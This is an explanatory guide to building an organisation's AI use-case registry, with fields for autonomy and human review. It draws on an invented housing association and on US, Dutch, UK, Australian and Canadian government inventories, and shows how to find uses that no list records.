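# Simple registries of AI use: how to build one and use it to find rising autonomy and missing review

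## What an AI use case registry is and what it can show

An AI use case registry is a structured list of an organisation's uses of AI, with a few facts about each. Companies, charities and public bodies keep registries to know which AI systems they have, who is responsible for each one, and how much people check what it does. Governments tend to call theirs an "inventory" or a "register". A registry can be as simple as a spreadsheet with one row per use. The row below, laid out vertically, comes from the registry of an invented housing association with 600 staff, which uses an AI system to handle tenants' repair requests.

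| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Repairs booking agent |
| Purpose | Get a contractor to each tenant who reports a fault |
| Owner | Head of repairs |
| Source | Bought from a software supplier |
| Status | In use |
| People affected | Tenants and contractors |
| Has access to | Tenants' messages, the repairs system, contractors' calendars |
| Does without a person | Reads each request, sets its urgency, books a contractor |
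| Reviewer and timing | Repairs supervisor, after the booking |
| Reviewer can | Change the urgency, move or cancel the visit |

These ten lines make up one *entry*, the registry's record of one *use case*, which is a single purpose for which the organisation uses AI in one setting. One product can have several use cases. If the association's staff use the same chat assistant to draft newsletters and to summarise complaints, the registry needs two entries, because a bad summary of a complaint can hurt a tenant in a way that a clumsy newsletter cannot. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues for much the same unit in economic research. The paper defines an "application" as one technology that an organisation uses for one purpose in one part of its business. Asking whether AI was built in-house or bought makes sense for a single application, but makes little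 sense for a whole firm that has dozens of them.

The system in the entry is an *agent*, an AI system that carries out steps with tools or accounts and does more than produce text or scores. It writes visits into a contractor's calendar, and the contractor acts on them. A chatbot that only told tenants which number to ring would not be an agent. The agent's *autonomy* is what it can do without a person performing the action, which here runs from reading the message to making the booking. *Review* is a person's check of that work, before or after it takes effect, with the power to reject or reverse it. A supervisor who could read the bookings but not cancel them would therefore not be reviewing them.

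### Autonomy and review are two questions

Autonomy and review get separate lines because either can change without the other. A system may take a wide range of actions under close review, as the repairs agent would if the supervisor had to approve every booking before it reached the contractor. Another may do little with no review, such as a filter that sorts the association's incoming email into folders and that nobody has checked since it was switched on. Neither is much of a worry. The more worrying systems are those that act widely with little review, and a manager can find them by sorting the registry on those two fields.

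Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, make the same distinction for public-sector systems but use different terms. They call what a system can perceive and affect its "agency", and how much it acts without human involvement its "autonomy". Their "agency" is therefore close to what the housing association records as autonomy, and high "autonomy" in their sense is close to a lack of review. They give four examples. In the simplest, a person gives a model the text of a document and carries the summary to another system by hand. A "supertool" can update a database or send a formal notice, but a person triggers every step. An "autonomous monitor" scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard unprompted, but cannot alter any official record. The last example is an agent that handles a procurement from start to finish and writes to authoritative records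 along the way, while a person watches but approves nothing. Safin and Balta see the highest barriers to deployment for this kind of agent. The repairs agent is a more limited version of it, since it commits a contractor's time without anybody's approval, although the supervisor can still cancel the visit before the van arrives.

Many published definitions put both questions on one scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, cites the OECD's description of autonomy as the ability to operate independently of human intervention or guidance. One scale in the compendium ends with a system that performs all tasks "without oversight or control". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise ranks systems by the rights they exercise without a human involved at the moment of action, from access to data up to delegating work to other systems, and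 pairs higher levels with different forms of oversight. There is a reasonable case for using one scale. Safin and Balta themselves think the two dimensions are linked in practice, because the less chance people have to correct a system's errors, the less an organisation can safely let it do.

These accounts describe how an organisation should set up a system, though. A registry is useful partly for finding where the pairing has failed, and a single score hides those failures. A "4" out of 5 could mean a powerful system with a diligent supervisor or a weaker system with no supervisor.

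Human review can also lapse while the software stays the same. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports the view of an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture, which had lost staff. A scale that measured only the software would show no change in such a department. Organisations sometimes loosen review deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve each action once agents work through long chains of them, and that organisations can relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. That may well be sensible, but it means the review line of an entry can go out of date while every other line stays accurate.

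### What a short entry leaves to other documents

The repairs entry is lightweight because it has few fields, and the owner of the use, here the head of repairs, can fill them in within minutes from what they already know. There is some evidence that adding questions to a form does not guarantee answers. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records from government registries covering 72 countries and mapped the questions onto 23 common fields. Broad forms often had many blanks, and forms with more fields were not necessarily more complete. This does not prove that short forms get better answers, since the registries differed in much else, including their reporting rules.

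A short form also has a drawback, because nobody can search a registry for information it never collected. Das and Guha found that registries rarely included questions about appeals, risks, legal bases or external evaluation. A short form has to focus on what the organisation most wants to find, and other documents have to cover the rest.

An *impact assessment* is one of those documents. It is usually written before a use begins, and it sets out who the use could harm and what would prevent that harm. A registry entry only needs to record whether an assessment exists. In the US, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, collects federal agencies' lists. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) includes a multiple-choice question on whether the agency has completed an impact assessment. Agencies answer it for deployed uses that they class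 as "high-impact", the federal label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety.

A blank in that field shows that no assessment is on record, but not whether the organisation ever did one. For example, the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register has an entry for a municipal model, now out of use, for helping to detect illegal subletting of social housing. The entry is in the category "Impactful algorithms", but its impact assessment field reads "Field not filled in".

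A *model card* describes what a developer built a model for, how well the model performs, and where it tends to fail. The card is the same for every buyer, so the housing association cannot use it to find out whether anyone checks the bookings. An *activity log* is the record that software writes as it runs. For the repairs agent, it would hold every message read and every visit booked. A registry entry is a standing description and contains none of this. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes this point about the European Union's register of high-risk AI systems, which records that a system exists and who provides it but does not link that record to what the system does while running.

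So the repairs entry shows what the head of repairs believes the agent does. If an update let the agent cancel visits as well as book them, the log would show the first cancellation on the day it happened, but the entry wouldn't mention cancellations until somebody edited it.

### From two city registers to 3,611 federal entries

Amsterdam and Helsinki each opened a public AI registry in September 2020, probably the first in the world. *Public AI Registers* (Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio, 2020) set out the idea for the two cities, which then had more than thirty AI projects between them. The first entries were for fairly ordinary services, such as Helsinki chatbots that recommended books or answered questions about pregnancy and parking, and an Amsterdam system that sorted residents' reports of problems into categories (Wray, 2020, *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail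 city systems*). (The Dutch government's own account, Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), puts the launch in 2019, but documents from the time point to 2020.) In the United States, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 13960*, signed in December 2020, required most federal agencies to list their current and planned AI uses every year, leaving out classified and sensitive ones, and to share the lists with each other and then with the public. Within 120 days of finishing its list, an agency had to plan how to correct or retire any use that conflicted with the order.

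A 2020 census found 157 AI uses across 64 of 142 federal agencies, according to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026), a study of three years of the federal list. In December 2022, Congress wrote agencies' existing duty to report their AI uses into law for five years (U.S. Code, *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases*, 2022). The consolidated list then grew from 710 entries for 2023 to 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025, partly because of changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries for 2024 to 425 for 2025, which is more than a quarter of that year's increase, because it had started to report research and development. A spokeswoman quoted in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* said that the agency's use had not changed much. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption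 across the federal government* (2026) attributes some of the overall growth to clearer reporting rules and some, probably, to real expansion, and notes that nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage were still pilots or not yet deployed. The duty to report has remained through several changes of policy, and following an executive order of September 2026, the Department of Commerce's list was renamed the *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory*.

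### Registries for citizens and registries for managers

Haataja and colleagues hoped that one registry would let citizens learn how algorithms affect their lives and object to them, and let civil servants manage their own systems. The two groups want rather different things from an entry, so it is clearer to treat public and internal registries as separate kinds.

The Dutch Algorithm Register is a public registry. Digital Government reported that more than 500 government bodies had published over 1,300 algorithms in it by April 2026. Amsterdam merged its own list into the register at the start of 2025. Officials write the entries for residents, explaining what each algorithm does, where the authority applies it, and how it affects people. Compulsory registries of government AI remain uncommon. Das and Guha cite an OECD survey of 36 countries in which 35 used AI somewhere in government, but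 only three reported a mandatory repository of uses.

An internal registry is for the people who run the systems and answer for them. It can name the supervisor, list the accounts that the agent works through, and record that bookings go out before anyone has read them. The US federal system has features of both internal and public registries. Agencies send a fuller list to OMB and publish a second version, from which they may remove entries or details that the law protects from disclosure. OMB does not let them withhold information because it is embarrassing or because a use is not public-facing. Agencies may also delete the column of identifiers from the public file, which makes it much harder to follow one use from year to year.

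Nearly all the evidence about registries comes from public ones, because outsiders can study only what organisations publish. Some findings probably carry over to internal registries better than others. Blank fields and vague purposes are likely in both kinds, because busy people fill them in. People should be less tempted to give flattering answers when only colleagues will read them, though this may not hold for an owner whose manager reads the registry.

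## Deciding what counts as a use and finding every one

The organisation first has to decide whether to give an entry to each model, product, agent or use case. Anything it doesn't count separately will share an entry with something else, and the registry won't record how the two differ.

### Models, products, agents and use cases

A *model* is the trained software underneath a product, such as the language model that generates a chat assistant's answers. A list of models is short, and it helps when a developer withdraws a model or a researcher finds a flaw in one. But it doesn't show what the models are used for, because the same model can draft a newsletter and book a plumber. The housing association may not even know which model its repairs supplier is using this month.

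*Products* are easier to list, because the finance team already pays for most of them. But two teams can buy the same product for different work. Das and colleagues found two Justice Department entries in the federal inventory with the identical title "Thomson Reuters CLEAR". One came from the firearms and explosives bureau and the other from the US National Central Bureau, the country's link to Interpol. A list of products would have merged them into one entry, with a single line for who checks the results at both bureaus.

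Counting *agents* suits security teams, who manage accounts and permissions. But a list of agents leaves out AI that takes no action itself, such as a score that staff use to decide which tenants to chase for rent, even if they rely on it heavily. The count is also unstable, because a supplier can split one agent into five without changing what the customer gets.

Some registries, including Canada's federal register, use a looser unit, the *system*. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the complete Canadian register, covers 409 systems. The US federal inventory counts use cases, which OMB defines by the "specific scenario" in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI.

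The use case is the best unit for finding missing review, because people review a piece of work and seldom review a whole product. But five entries may all depend on one supplier, which nobody will notice unless each entry names the product. Departments may also interpret "specific scenario" differently, so one may report a single scenario where another reports twelve. Das and Guha warn against reading government registries as a census of AI, because the reporting units and the rules on what to include differ between registries. The same warning applies to a board that wants to know whether its organisation has "more AI" than a neighbour.

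### When one tool needs several entries

Creating a new entry whenever the purpose, permissions or review arrangement differs removes most of the ambiguity about what counts as a use. For example, if the hypothetical housing association already uses an AI office assistant for newsletters and complaint summaries, it would add a new entry when it starts using the same assistant to reply to tenants about their rent.

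| | Newsletter drafts | Complaint summaries | Rent statement replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Tell tenants the news | Help staff decide complaints | Send tenants their balance |
| Permissions | Files that the writer opens | Complaints folder, read only | Shared inbox, rent accounts, sending email |
| Review | The writer edits each draft | The case handler, who also has the original letter | An officer reads a sample each month, after sending |

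The finance team sees one licence here, but the rule requires three entries, and the third is the one a manager would want to know about. A single entry for "office assistant" would probably state that staff check the output, which is true of the newsletters but not of the rent statements.

A difference in review is enough to split an entry, because the registry is meant to record such differences. If complaint handlers in one office read the original letter alongside the summary, and handlers in another read only the summary, the association needs two entries, even though the tool, purpose and folder are the same.

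Many other differences don't require a separate entry. If forty people draft letters with the assistant, each reads their own draft, and the assistant can't send anything, one entry covers them all. A new version of the model doesn't need a new entry unless it has new permissions. The repairs agent takes several steps, but they serve one purpose and the same supervisor reviews the result, so it needs only one entry. If the association later let it approve contractors' invoices, with somebody in finance checking the payments, that use would need a second entry.

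A practical way to apply the rule is to start with one entry and split it as soon as the answer to a question is "it depends". This keeps the number of rows down, which helps because people are unlikely to read a registry with hundreds of near-identical rows.

### Embedded AI, pilots, retired uses and agents that create agents

Much of an organisation's AI arrives inside software it bought for another reason. An accounting package gains a feature that matches invoices, or a phone system starts to summarise calls. OMB requires agencies to report AI whether it is standalone or part of another application, and regardless of who built it. But this is hard to do. According to DOJ OIG, the Justice Department's inspector general, the FBI complained that commercial products may contain AI that a buyer cannot verify without technical details, which the bureau doesn't usually get.

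A housing association has less leverage over suppliers than the FBI, but it can still ask, at each purchase and renewal, which features use AI, which are on by default, what they can change, and whether the supplier will give notice before adding more. If the supplier won't answer, the entry should record that, since it is more useful than writing "no AI" without confirmation.

Pilots belong in the registry too. OMB asks for uses in development, acquisition or a limited trial. A small organisation could reasonably start later, when the system first uses real records or affects real people. A trial of the repairs agent on 50 tenants' messages would already send contractors to people's homes, at a stage when nobody has yet settled who reviews what.

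A registry also needs a rule for when research counts as a use. OMB excludes basic and applied research unless the aim is to build something for the agency's own use or the AI already significantly influences outcomes for individuals.

Retired uses are easy to drop too early. Federal agencies must report a retired use in one more inventory and may then leave it out. For an internal registry, the date matters less than whether anyone has removed the system's access. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes security practices, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents. An agent that nobody uses may still have a working login to the rent accounts. The association should keep the agent's row until someone has closed that login, and then mark it as retired.

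A registry with one entry per agent would not work for agents that create other agents, as some research tools already do. *AI in Small Business Contracting*, a May 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, quotes an expert who suggested that agencies use "deep research" tools, in which one agent runs repeated searches and calls on additional agents to assess what it finds. Dozens of these additional agents might exist for only a few minutes each, so an entry for each one would be useless by the time someone had written it.

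The splitting rule works fairly well for helper agents. Helpers that share the parent agent's purpose, permissions and review belong under the parent's entry, which should record that it can create them. A helper needs its own entry if it gets separate permissions, starts work on something else, or comes under a different reviewer. It should also have one if it keeps running after the parent's task has finished, because the parent's reviewer has probably stopped checking by then.

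### Twenty tasks that US agencies report once

Even a well-chosen unit can produce more rows than anyone will fill in. OMB concluded that it was impractical to collect a separate report on every use of ordinary commercial AI, so for 2025 it listed 20 common tasks that an agency may report once, however many offices perform them. The tasks include summarising meetings, sorting email, writing first drafts, generating code, booking travel and unlocking phones with facial recognition. Any use an agency judges high-impact still needs its own entry. According to Das and colleagues, the 2024 form covered general commercial products with a question in each entry, and the 2025 release moved them to a separate file.

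The grouped form collects very little information. OSHRC's *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), from the small commission that hears workplace safety disputes, has columns for the task, examples of commercial products, whether the agency does the task, which product it uses and roughly how many people have it. The US International Trade Commission (USITC) found no uses to report beyond the grouped ones. Its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists Microsoft's M365 Copilot for summarizing meetings, sorting email and writing first drafts, with "1-100" users for each. It doesn't record whether Copilot can also move, delete or answer messages.

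Bigger departments have the same gap on a larger scale. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* comes with a list of estimated licence counts for the whole department, grouped by category. Government Executive (2026) counted 102 individual entries that ran on some version of Copilot, but those are the uses that agencies chose or had to describe one by one. Everyday use of Copilot, which probably involves far more people, has no purpose, owner or reviewer on record.

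OMB's grouping is understandable, because thousands of rows about editing text would have buried the entries that matter. But OMB grouped by task, and tools used for the same task can have very different permissions. One of the 20 tasks is managing or implementing security controls for information systems. A tool that can lock staff out of their accounts could fall under that heading, and unless the agency classed it as high-impact, it would get the same single line as a grammar checker.

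The housing association could group uses by different criteria and still keep most of the saving. One shared entry could cover all AI whose output goes only to the person who asked for it, as long as no decision about a tenant depends on that output. This entry would include newsletter drafts. It would exclude complaint summaries, because decisions about tenants depend on them, and rent statement replies, because the assistant sends them itself.

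### Five ways of looking for uses

Once the association knows what it is counting, it has to find it. No single method comes close to finding everything.

| Method | Good at finding | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | Everyday use of assistants, and the reason for it | Automations with no regular user, features that staff don't think of as AI, use they would rather not admit |
| Purchase records | Paid products and who ordered them | Free tools, features added to existing software, scripts written in-house |
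| Account and permission logs | Agents and apps with access to the organisation's systems | Agents working under a person's own login, tools with no connection to those systems |
| Network traffic | Connections to known AI services, whoever pays | AI on a supplier's servers, personal phones, the purpose of the use |
| Interviews | How people do the work and who checks it | Teams that nobody interviews, and staff who have left |

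The survey question "Do you use AI?" invites staff to think of chatbots. A better question is whether any software their team uses writes, sorts, scores, books or replies, and OMB's 20 tasks can serve as a checklist. The survey also has to reach everyone, including teams nobody thinks of as technical.

Purchase records can be out of date, and even a perfect list of licences would miss many uses of AI. FedScoop reported that auditors at the Small Business Administration (SBA), the US agency that supports small firms with loans and contracts, found that its lists of hardware, software and licences were not always up to date. Officials attributed this to a move to a new management system. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), agents often never go through procurement, because they begin as a plugin, a setting in an existing product,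 or a quick script that somebody later connects to several systems.

Logs of accounts and permissions are the best place to look for systems that act, since an agent generally needs some access to change anything. For the association, this means checking the apps connected to its email and files, the accounts that don't belong to a person, and the keys that let one program control another. The log will show that something called "svc-helper-2" can send email, but it won't show why and may not show for whom. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which draws on a different survey, reports that only 28% of respondents could reliably trace agents' actions back to a person or system in all their environments.

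Network traffic shows some uses that the logs miss, such as a free chatbot that staff open in a browser. It is a poor way to find AI embedded in other software, because a connection to the accounting supplier looks the same whether or not the supplier runs a model. Monitoring staff's browsing also reduces their trust and may create legal problems, so a small organisation may decide against it.

A more indirect method is to look for signs of AI-written text in public documents, as *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) does. The paper contrasts this with purchase records and self-reported lists, which show what an organisation has licensed or acknowledged but may not show who uses language models day to day. According to the paper, those records are still more reliable and more detailed. They are also more useful for a registry, because a paragraph that seems AI-written doesn't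 show which tool wrote it or who checked it.

Interviews are slow, so the association should probably leave them until last. It could start with the logs and purchase records, which take little of other people's time to pull, then send the survey, and then interview the teams where the results disagree. For example, it would be worth talking to the lettings team if the logs show an agent there that nobody on the team mentioned.

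### How much organisations miss

The most quoted figure on unknown agents comes from the Cloud Security Alliance survey with the finding on decommissioning. In January 2026, 418 IT and security professionals at organisations of various sizes answered it online. In the previous year, 82% had discovered at least one agent or workflow that security or IT hadn't known about, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% were highly confident in their visibility. Unknown agents turned up most often in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%), followed by online software with built-in automation (40%) and developer-made workflows (40%).

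The 82% should be read with care because Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The question was also broad. It covered any "agent or workflow", and one discovery in a year was enough for a yes, so a large company that knew about 99% of its agents could still answer yes. The press release claims that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but an agent that someone discovered last spring is now a known one. The 82% and the 68% also contradict each other less than the Alliance suggests, since an organisation that searches hard will find more unknown agents and may have good reason for its confidence. The survey does support the conclusion that unknown agents are common, and that an organisation that has never looked shouldn't assume it has none.

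The survey behind *The Visibility Gap*, commissioned by the identity software company Strata, asked whether organisations kept a registry of their agents. Only 21% had one that updated in real time. Another 32% had records that did not, 32% planned to build a registry within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. The registries were often scattered. Respondents named a custom or standalone database (60%), the system that manages logins (42%), an internal service registry (34%) and an outside platform (17%), and some named more than one. Strata has an interest in these findings, and "real-time" is a demanding standard. A housing association with a few dozen uses could manage with a spreadsheet that someone updates every month. The scattering seems a more serious problem, because people can easily mistake two partial lists for a complete one.

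GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the AI use lists of 20 federal agencies and found that five provided comprehensive information, while the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Some left out required facts, such as the stage a use had reached or whether the agency could release the entry, and two included uses that the agencies later decided weren't AI. These faults are mostly in existing entries, so they give little indication of how many uses were never listed. Missing uses are harder to audit because the auditor has to find something the agency didn't. Das and colleagues cite a later review of agencies' plans for complying with OMB's 2024 rules, which found that nearly half the plans did not explain how the agency would make its list comprehensive.

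The Small Business Administration had a machine-learning tool for preventing fraud in pandemic loans from 2021, but it published no AI inventory for 2021 through 2023. Officials told the Government Accountability Office that this was because they believed they had nothing to report. They had not asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer. In 2024 the agency introduced a central form to collect uses from across the agency. An internal list from that year had 21 entries, though some of the systems never went into use.

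Then the SBA failed to publish that list. By the time GAO asked why, the staff responsible had left and nobody had documented the decisions. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* adds that the agency's chief information officer changed several times early in the second Trump administration. The SBA paused all its AI uses in March 2025 and published its first inventory a year later, with seven entries. All seven had start dates in 2025, but officials said the uses were in early development and had no end users yet. GAO recommended written procedures that say who does what, and the SBA agreed.

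In September 2026 the agency's inspector general found that the inventory also left out a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026). The inspector general thought the pilot met the definition of high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. Contracting documents from January showed a $300,000 deal with the software company Palantir for an "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp". If that is the same pilot, as seems likely, comparing the inventory with purchase records would have caught the omission. The inspector general recommended a process for collecting uses from the whole agency, two years after the SBA had introduced a form for that purpose.

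A public list can also be incomplete even when the organisation knows what it has. The FBI's January 2026 inventory had 50 uses, and in August its chief AI officer said the bureau had 139 approved uses, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). A spokesperson said the additional approvals would appear in the next annual inventory. An approved use may not have started, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a yearly list can clearly fall far behind.

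### Estimating the missing uses from two lists

The housing association can roughly estimate how many uses it has missed by comparing two searches. Suppose, with invented figures, that it finds 30 uses through a staff survey and 24 in its logs, with 18 appearing in both. It has then found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different uses.

The overlap between the survey and the logs gives an estimate of the total number of uses. The survey found 30 uses, including 18 of the 24 in the logs, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all uses, the total is 40. The general formula is the first count times the second, divided by the overlap: 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. The two lists together contain 36 different uses, so about four are missing from both. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, catch a second batch, and see how many carry a mark.

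With numbers this small, chance could easily make the estimate about three too high or too low. A bigger problem is that the method assumes the two lists are independent, meaning that a use in the logs is no more or less likely to be in the survey. This is rarely true in an office. Official tools have accounts, so they appear in the logs, and staff feel free to mention them in the survey. Unofficial tools are often missing from both. The following invented figures produce the same three counts as before, but the true total is 45.

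| | True number | Survey finds | Logs find | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official tools | 25 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 25 |
| Unofficial tools | 20 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| All together | 45 | 30 | 24 | 18 | 40 |

The survey finds only 30 of the 45 uses here. Checking it against the logs makes it look better than that, because the logs cover mostly official tools, which the survey is good at finding. The real gap is nine uses, eight of them unofficial.

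Estimating the numbers of official and unofficial tools separately gives the right answer in this example, and is worth trying when the association can tell the two apart. But the result is fragile, because one more match among the unofficial tools would cut the estimate of their number from 20 to about 13.

The two lists can also overlap less than they would if they were independent, which makes the estimate too high. This can happen when staff report the assistants they type into, while the logs pick up automations that nobody opens. With 12 uses on both lists instead of 18, the estimate would be 60 instead of 40. Some uses have no chance of appearing on either list, such as a complaint that someone pastes into a chatbot on their own phone and doesn't mention, and the estimate can't account for those. Since official tools tend to make up most of what both searches find, it is safest for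 the association to treat 40 as a minimum.

All of this depends on recognising the same use when it appears twice. If the person comparing the lists overlooks three of the 18 matches, the estimate rises from 40 to 48. Matches are easy to miss because the same use can appear as "rent emails" in the survey and "svc-helper-2" in the log. Das and colleagues faced this problem when they compared the federal lists for 2024 and 2025. They matched titles exactly, scored the remaining pairs for similarity and then checked likely pairs by hand. This produced 1,332 pairs, though the shorter list had more than 2,000 entries. They did not assume that the unmatched entries were new or discontinued, because an agency could have renamed, merged or split an entry.

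Comparing lists that different officials keep for different reasons is harder still. Lurie and colleagues (2026), whose work Das and colleagues describe as the closest precedent for their own, compared the federal inventory with the notices agencies publish about systems holding records on individuals and the requests they file before collecting information from the public. An AI system that appears in a privacy notice but not in the inventory is, in principle, worth investigating, but Lurie and colleagues had difficulty tracing systems from one source to another because the inventory lacked lasting identifiers, came out only once a year, and described some systems in much finer detail than others. The housing association has an easier job because it draws up both lists itself. If its survey asks which account each tool works through, most of the matching will already be done when it compares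 the lists.

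## Choosing the fields

The repairs agent's entry had ten fields. A reasonable minimum record for an organisation like the housing association would add five more: a permanent identifier, a count of how much the agent does, a reference to any impact assessment, and the dates of the last and next checks. Eleven of the 15 fields help a manager find systems that act without review. The other four are administrative, but the registry would be hard to run without them.

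| Field | Permitted answers | Why it is there | Who can answer | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A number, never reused | Follows the use when its name changes | Registry keeper | Admin |
| Name | Short text, with the product's name | Lets staff recognise the entry | Owner | Admin |
| Purpose | One sentence | Shows when a tool has spread to other work | Owner | Gaps |
| Owner | One person's name and post | Somebody has to answer for the use | Head of department | Gaps |
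| Source | Bought, built in-house, part of other software, or free; supplier's name | Shows whom to ask about changes | Finance or IT | Admin |
| Status | Planned, trial, in use, stopped, or retired (access closed) | Separates live uses from the rest | Owner, with IT | Gaps |
| People affected | Tenants, applicants, staff, contractors, or only the user | Puts the serious uses first | Owner | Gaps |
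| Has access to | Each system, marked "read" or "change" | Shows what the system could alter | IT | Gaps |
| Does without a person | A fixed level, then a list of actions | Records autonomy | Owner, with IT | Gaps |
| Reviewer and timing | A post or "nobody"; before or after the work takes effect; all or a sample | Records review | Owner and reviewer | Gaps |
| Reviewer can | Reject, change, reverse, or none of these | Shows whether the check has any force | Reviewer | Gaps |
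| Volume | Actions or outputs a month, counted or estimated | Shows whether the review is possible | IT, or the owner | Gaps |
| Impact assessment | Yes, with a date and link; or no | Points to the longer document | Owner | Admin |
| Last checked | Date and name | Shows how old the answers are | Registry keeper | Gaps |
| Next check | Date | Makes an overdue entry easy to spot | Registry keeper | Gaps |

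The registry keeper is whoever maintains the list, probably as a small part of another job. The owner can fill in most of an entry within minutes, but access is a question for IT, because people who use a tool every day often don't know what permissions it has. Asking both also helps catch errors, because one of them must be wrong if their answers conflict. For example, the head of repairs may believe that the agent only reads contractors' calendars, while IT has marked them "change".

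The identifier should carry no meaning, because departments merge and products get new names. Federal agencies put the year in their 2023 identifiers and later switched to another format. The 2024 public file had no identifiers, and 704 entries in the 2025 file lacked one. As a result, Das and colleagues could not use identifiers to link any entry from one year to the next. OMB's rule that an agency must never reuse the identifier of a retired use is worth copying.

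The owner field should name a person as well as a post, since a post can be vacant for months. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, which sets the rules for Australian federal agencies' internal registers, requires a name and an email address. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the guidance for the UK's public records, recommends a team address because individuals leave and a published name makes targeted phishing easier. Each rule is sensible for its readers, but the Australian one better suits the housing association because its registry is internal.

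The registry needs a volume field so that readers can judge whether the stated review could really happen. The UK guidance gives the example of a fictional council that uses an algorithm to allocate about 3,000 school places a year. The admissions team "sense checks" the allocations before a director approves them. Without the volume figure, readers could not judge how thorough that check is. The field should count what the system does, such as bookings made, rather than how many staff have a licence.

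The table leaves out two fields that many governments use: the type of AI, such as computer vision or generative AI, and a risk rating. A wrong booking does the same harm to a tenant whichever type of AI made it, and a list of permissions is a better guide to what a system can do than the label "agentic". Australian agencies record two risk ratings, one before safeguards and one after, and take both from an impact assessment. Without such an assessment, the housing association would be asking owners to rate the risk of their own systems. It can sort the entries more fairly by who is affected, what the system does alone, and who reviews it.

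### What governments ask

Government registries have a few basic fields in common but little else. Every registry that Das and Guha compared records a name and a responsible organisation, and nearly all record a description, the type of technology and the stage of development. By their count, only the US collects information on appeals, only the US and the Netherlands on risks, and only the US and France on outside evaluation.

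That count is probably too low for the UK, whose full record has a field for appeals and a section on risks. Das and Guha may have worked from shorter summaries of the UK records, which would also explain why those records came out almost 100% complete.

The public files for the US federal list had 10 columns in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. These counts slightly overstate the number of questions. Eleven of the 62 columns in 2024 were for explaining an answer of "Other" or "No". OMB's guidance for 2025 lists 32 fields, 23 general and nine for deployed high-impact uses. The file has 36 columns partly because some questions fill two, such as the one that covers both how the agency obtained the system and the vendor's name.

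A registry with many fields can still fail to reveal missing review. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required agencies to state, for uses that could affect people's rights or safety, whether the AI could act without direct human involvement. OMB dropped the question for 2025. None of the 36 remaining columns records what a system does alone or who checks its everyday output. One question covers "independent review", but it refers to an evaluation of the use as a whole.

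| | US, 2025 | UK | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Contact email | Senior responsible owner | Name and email |
| What the system does | Free text on its outputs | How it fits into the decision | Free text description |
| Who checks the output | Not asked | Human decisions and review | Not asked |
| Volume | Not asked | Frequency and scale of use | Not asked |
| Dates of checks | Not asked | Maintenance arrangements | Last and next review, high-risk uses only |
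| Appeals | Deployed high-impact uses only | Asked | Not asked |

The UK record is the most useful of the three for finding gaps. Officials explain how the tool fits into a decision, what information it gives staff, how often they use it, what training they need, who can override it and how people can appeal. The guidance suggests about 150 words for all this, but the rest of the record is long. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021), last updated in May 2025, has a summary sheet and eight further sheets. According to the guidance, most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information, and several other people may then have to approve it.

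At that rate, recording the 36 uses in the invented housing association example would take 108 to 180 hours, or roughly three to five weeks of one person's time. Three to five hours per record is reasonable for explaining a benefits algorithm to the public, but too long for a list that somebody has to keep up to date. The UK had published 59 records by May 2025, three and a half years after the standard first appeared, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). It had added 53 of them in the previous 12 months, after the government made the records compulsory for central departments. In the same update, the service announced clearer prompts for each field, which it hoped would reduce redrafting.

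Australia's register is closer in purpose to the housing association's, because it is internal and meant mainly to link each use to an accountable person. It has 13 compulsory fields, plus the two review dates for high-risk uses, and agencies send it to the Digital Transformation Agency every six months. An official could fill in all 15 without finding out whether anyone reads the system's output. Agencies could easily fix this, because the Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight* lets them add their own fields or reuse an existing register.

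Canada's first federal register has a similar weakness. *Bureaucratic Silences* found that 86% of the listed systems were for internal efficiency, and that the entries described the systems technically but obscured the judgement, training and handling of uncertainty needed to run them. The paper argues that the register presents AI as "reliable tooling" rather than as decisions that people can contest. A second version, due by the end of 2026, will replace it.

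### Few fields or many

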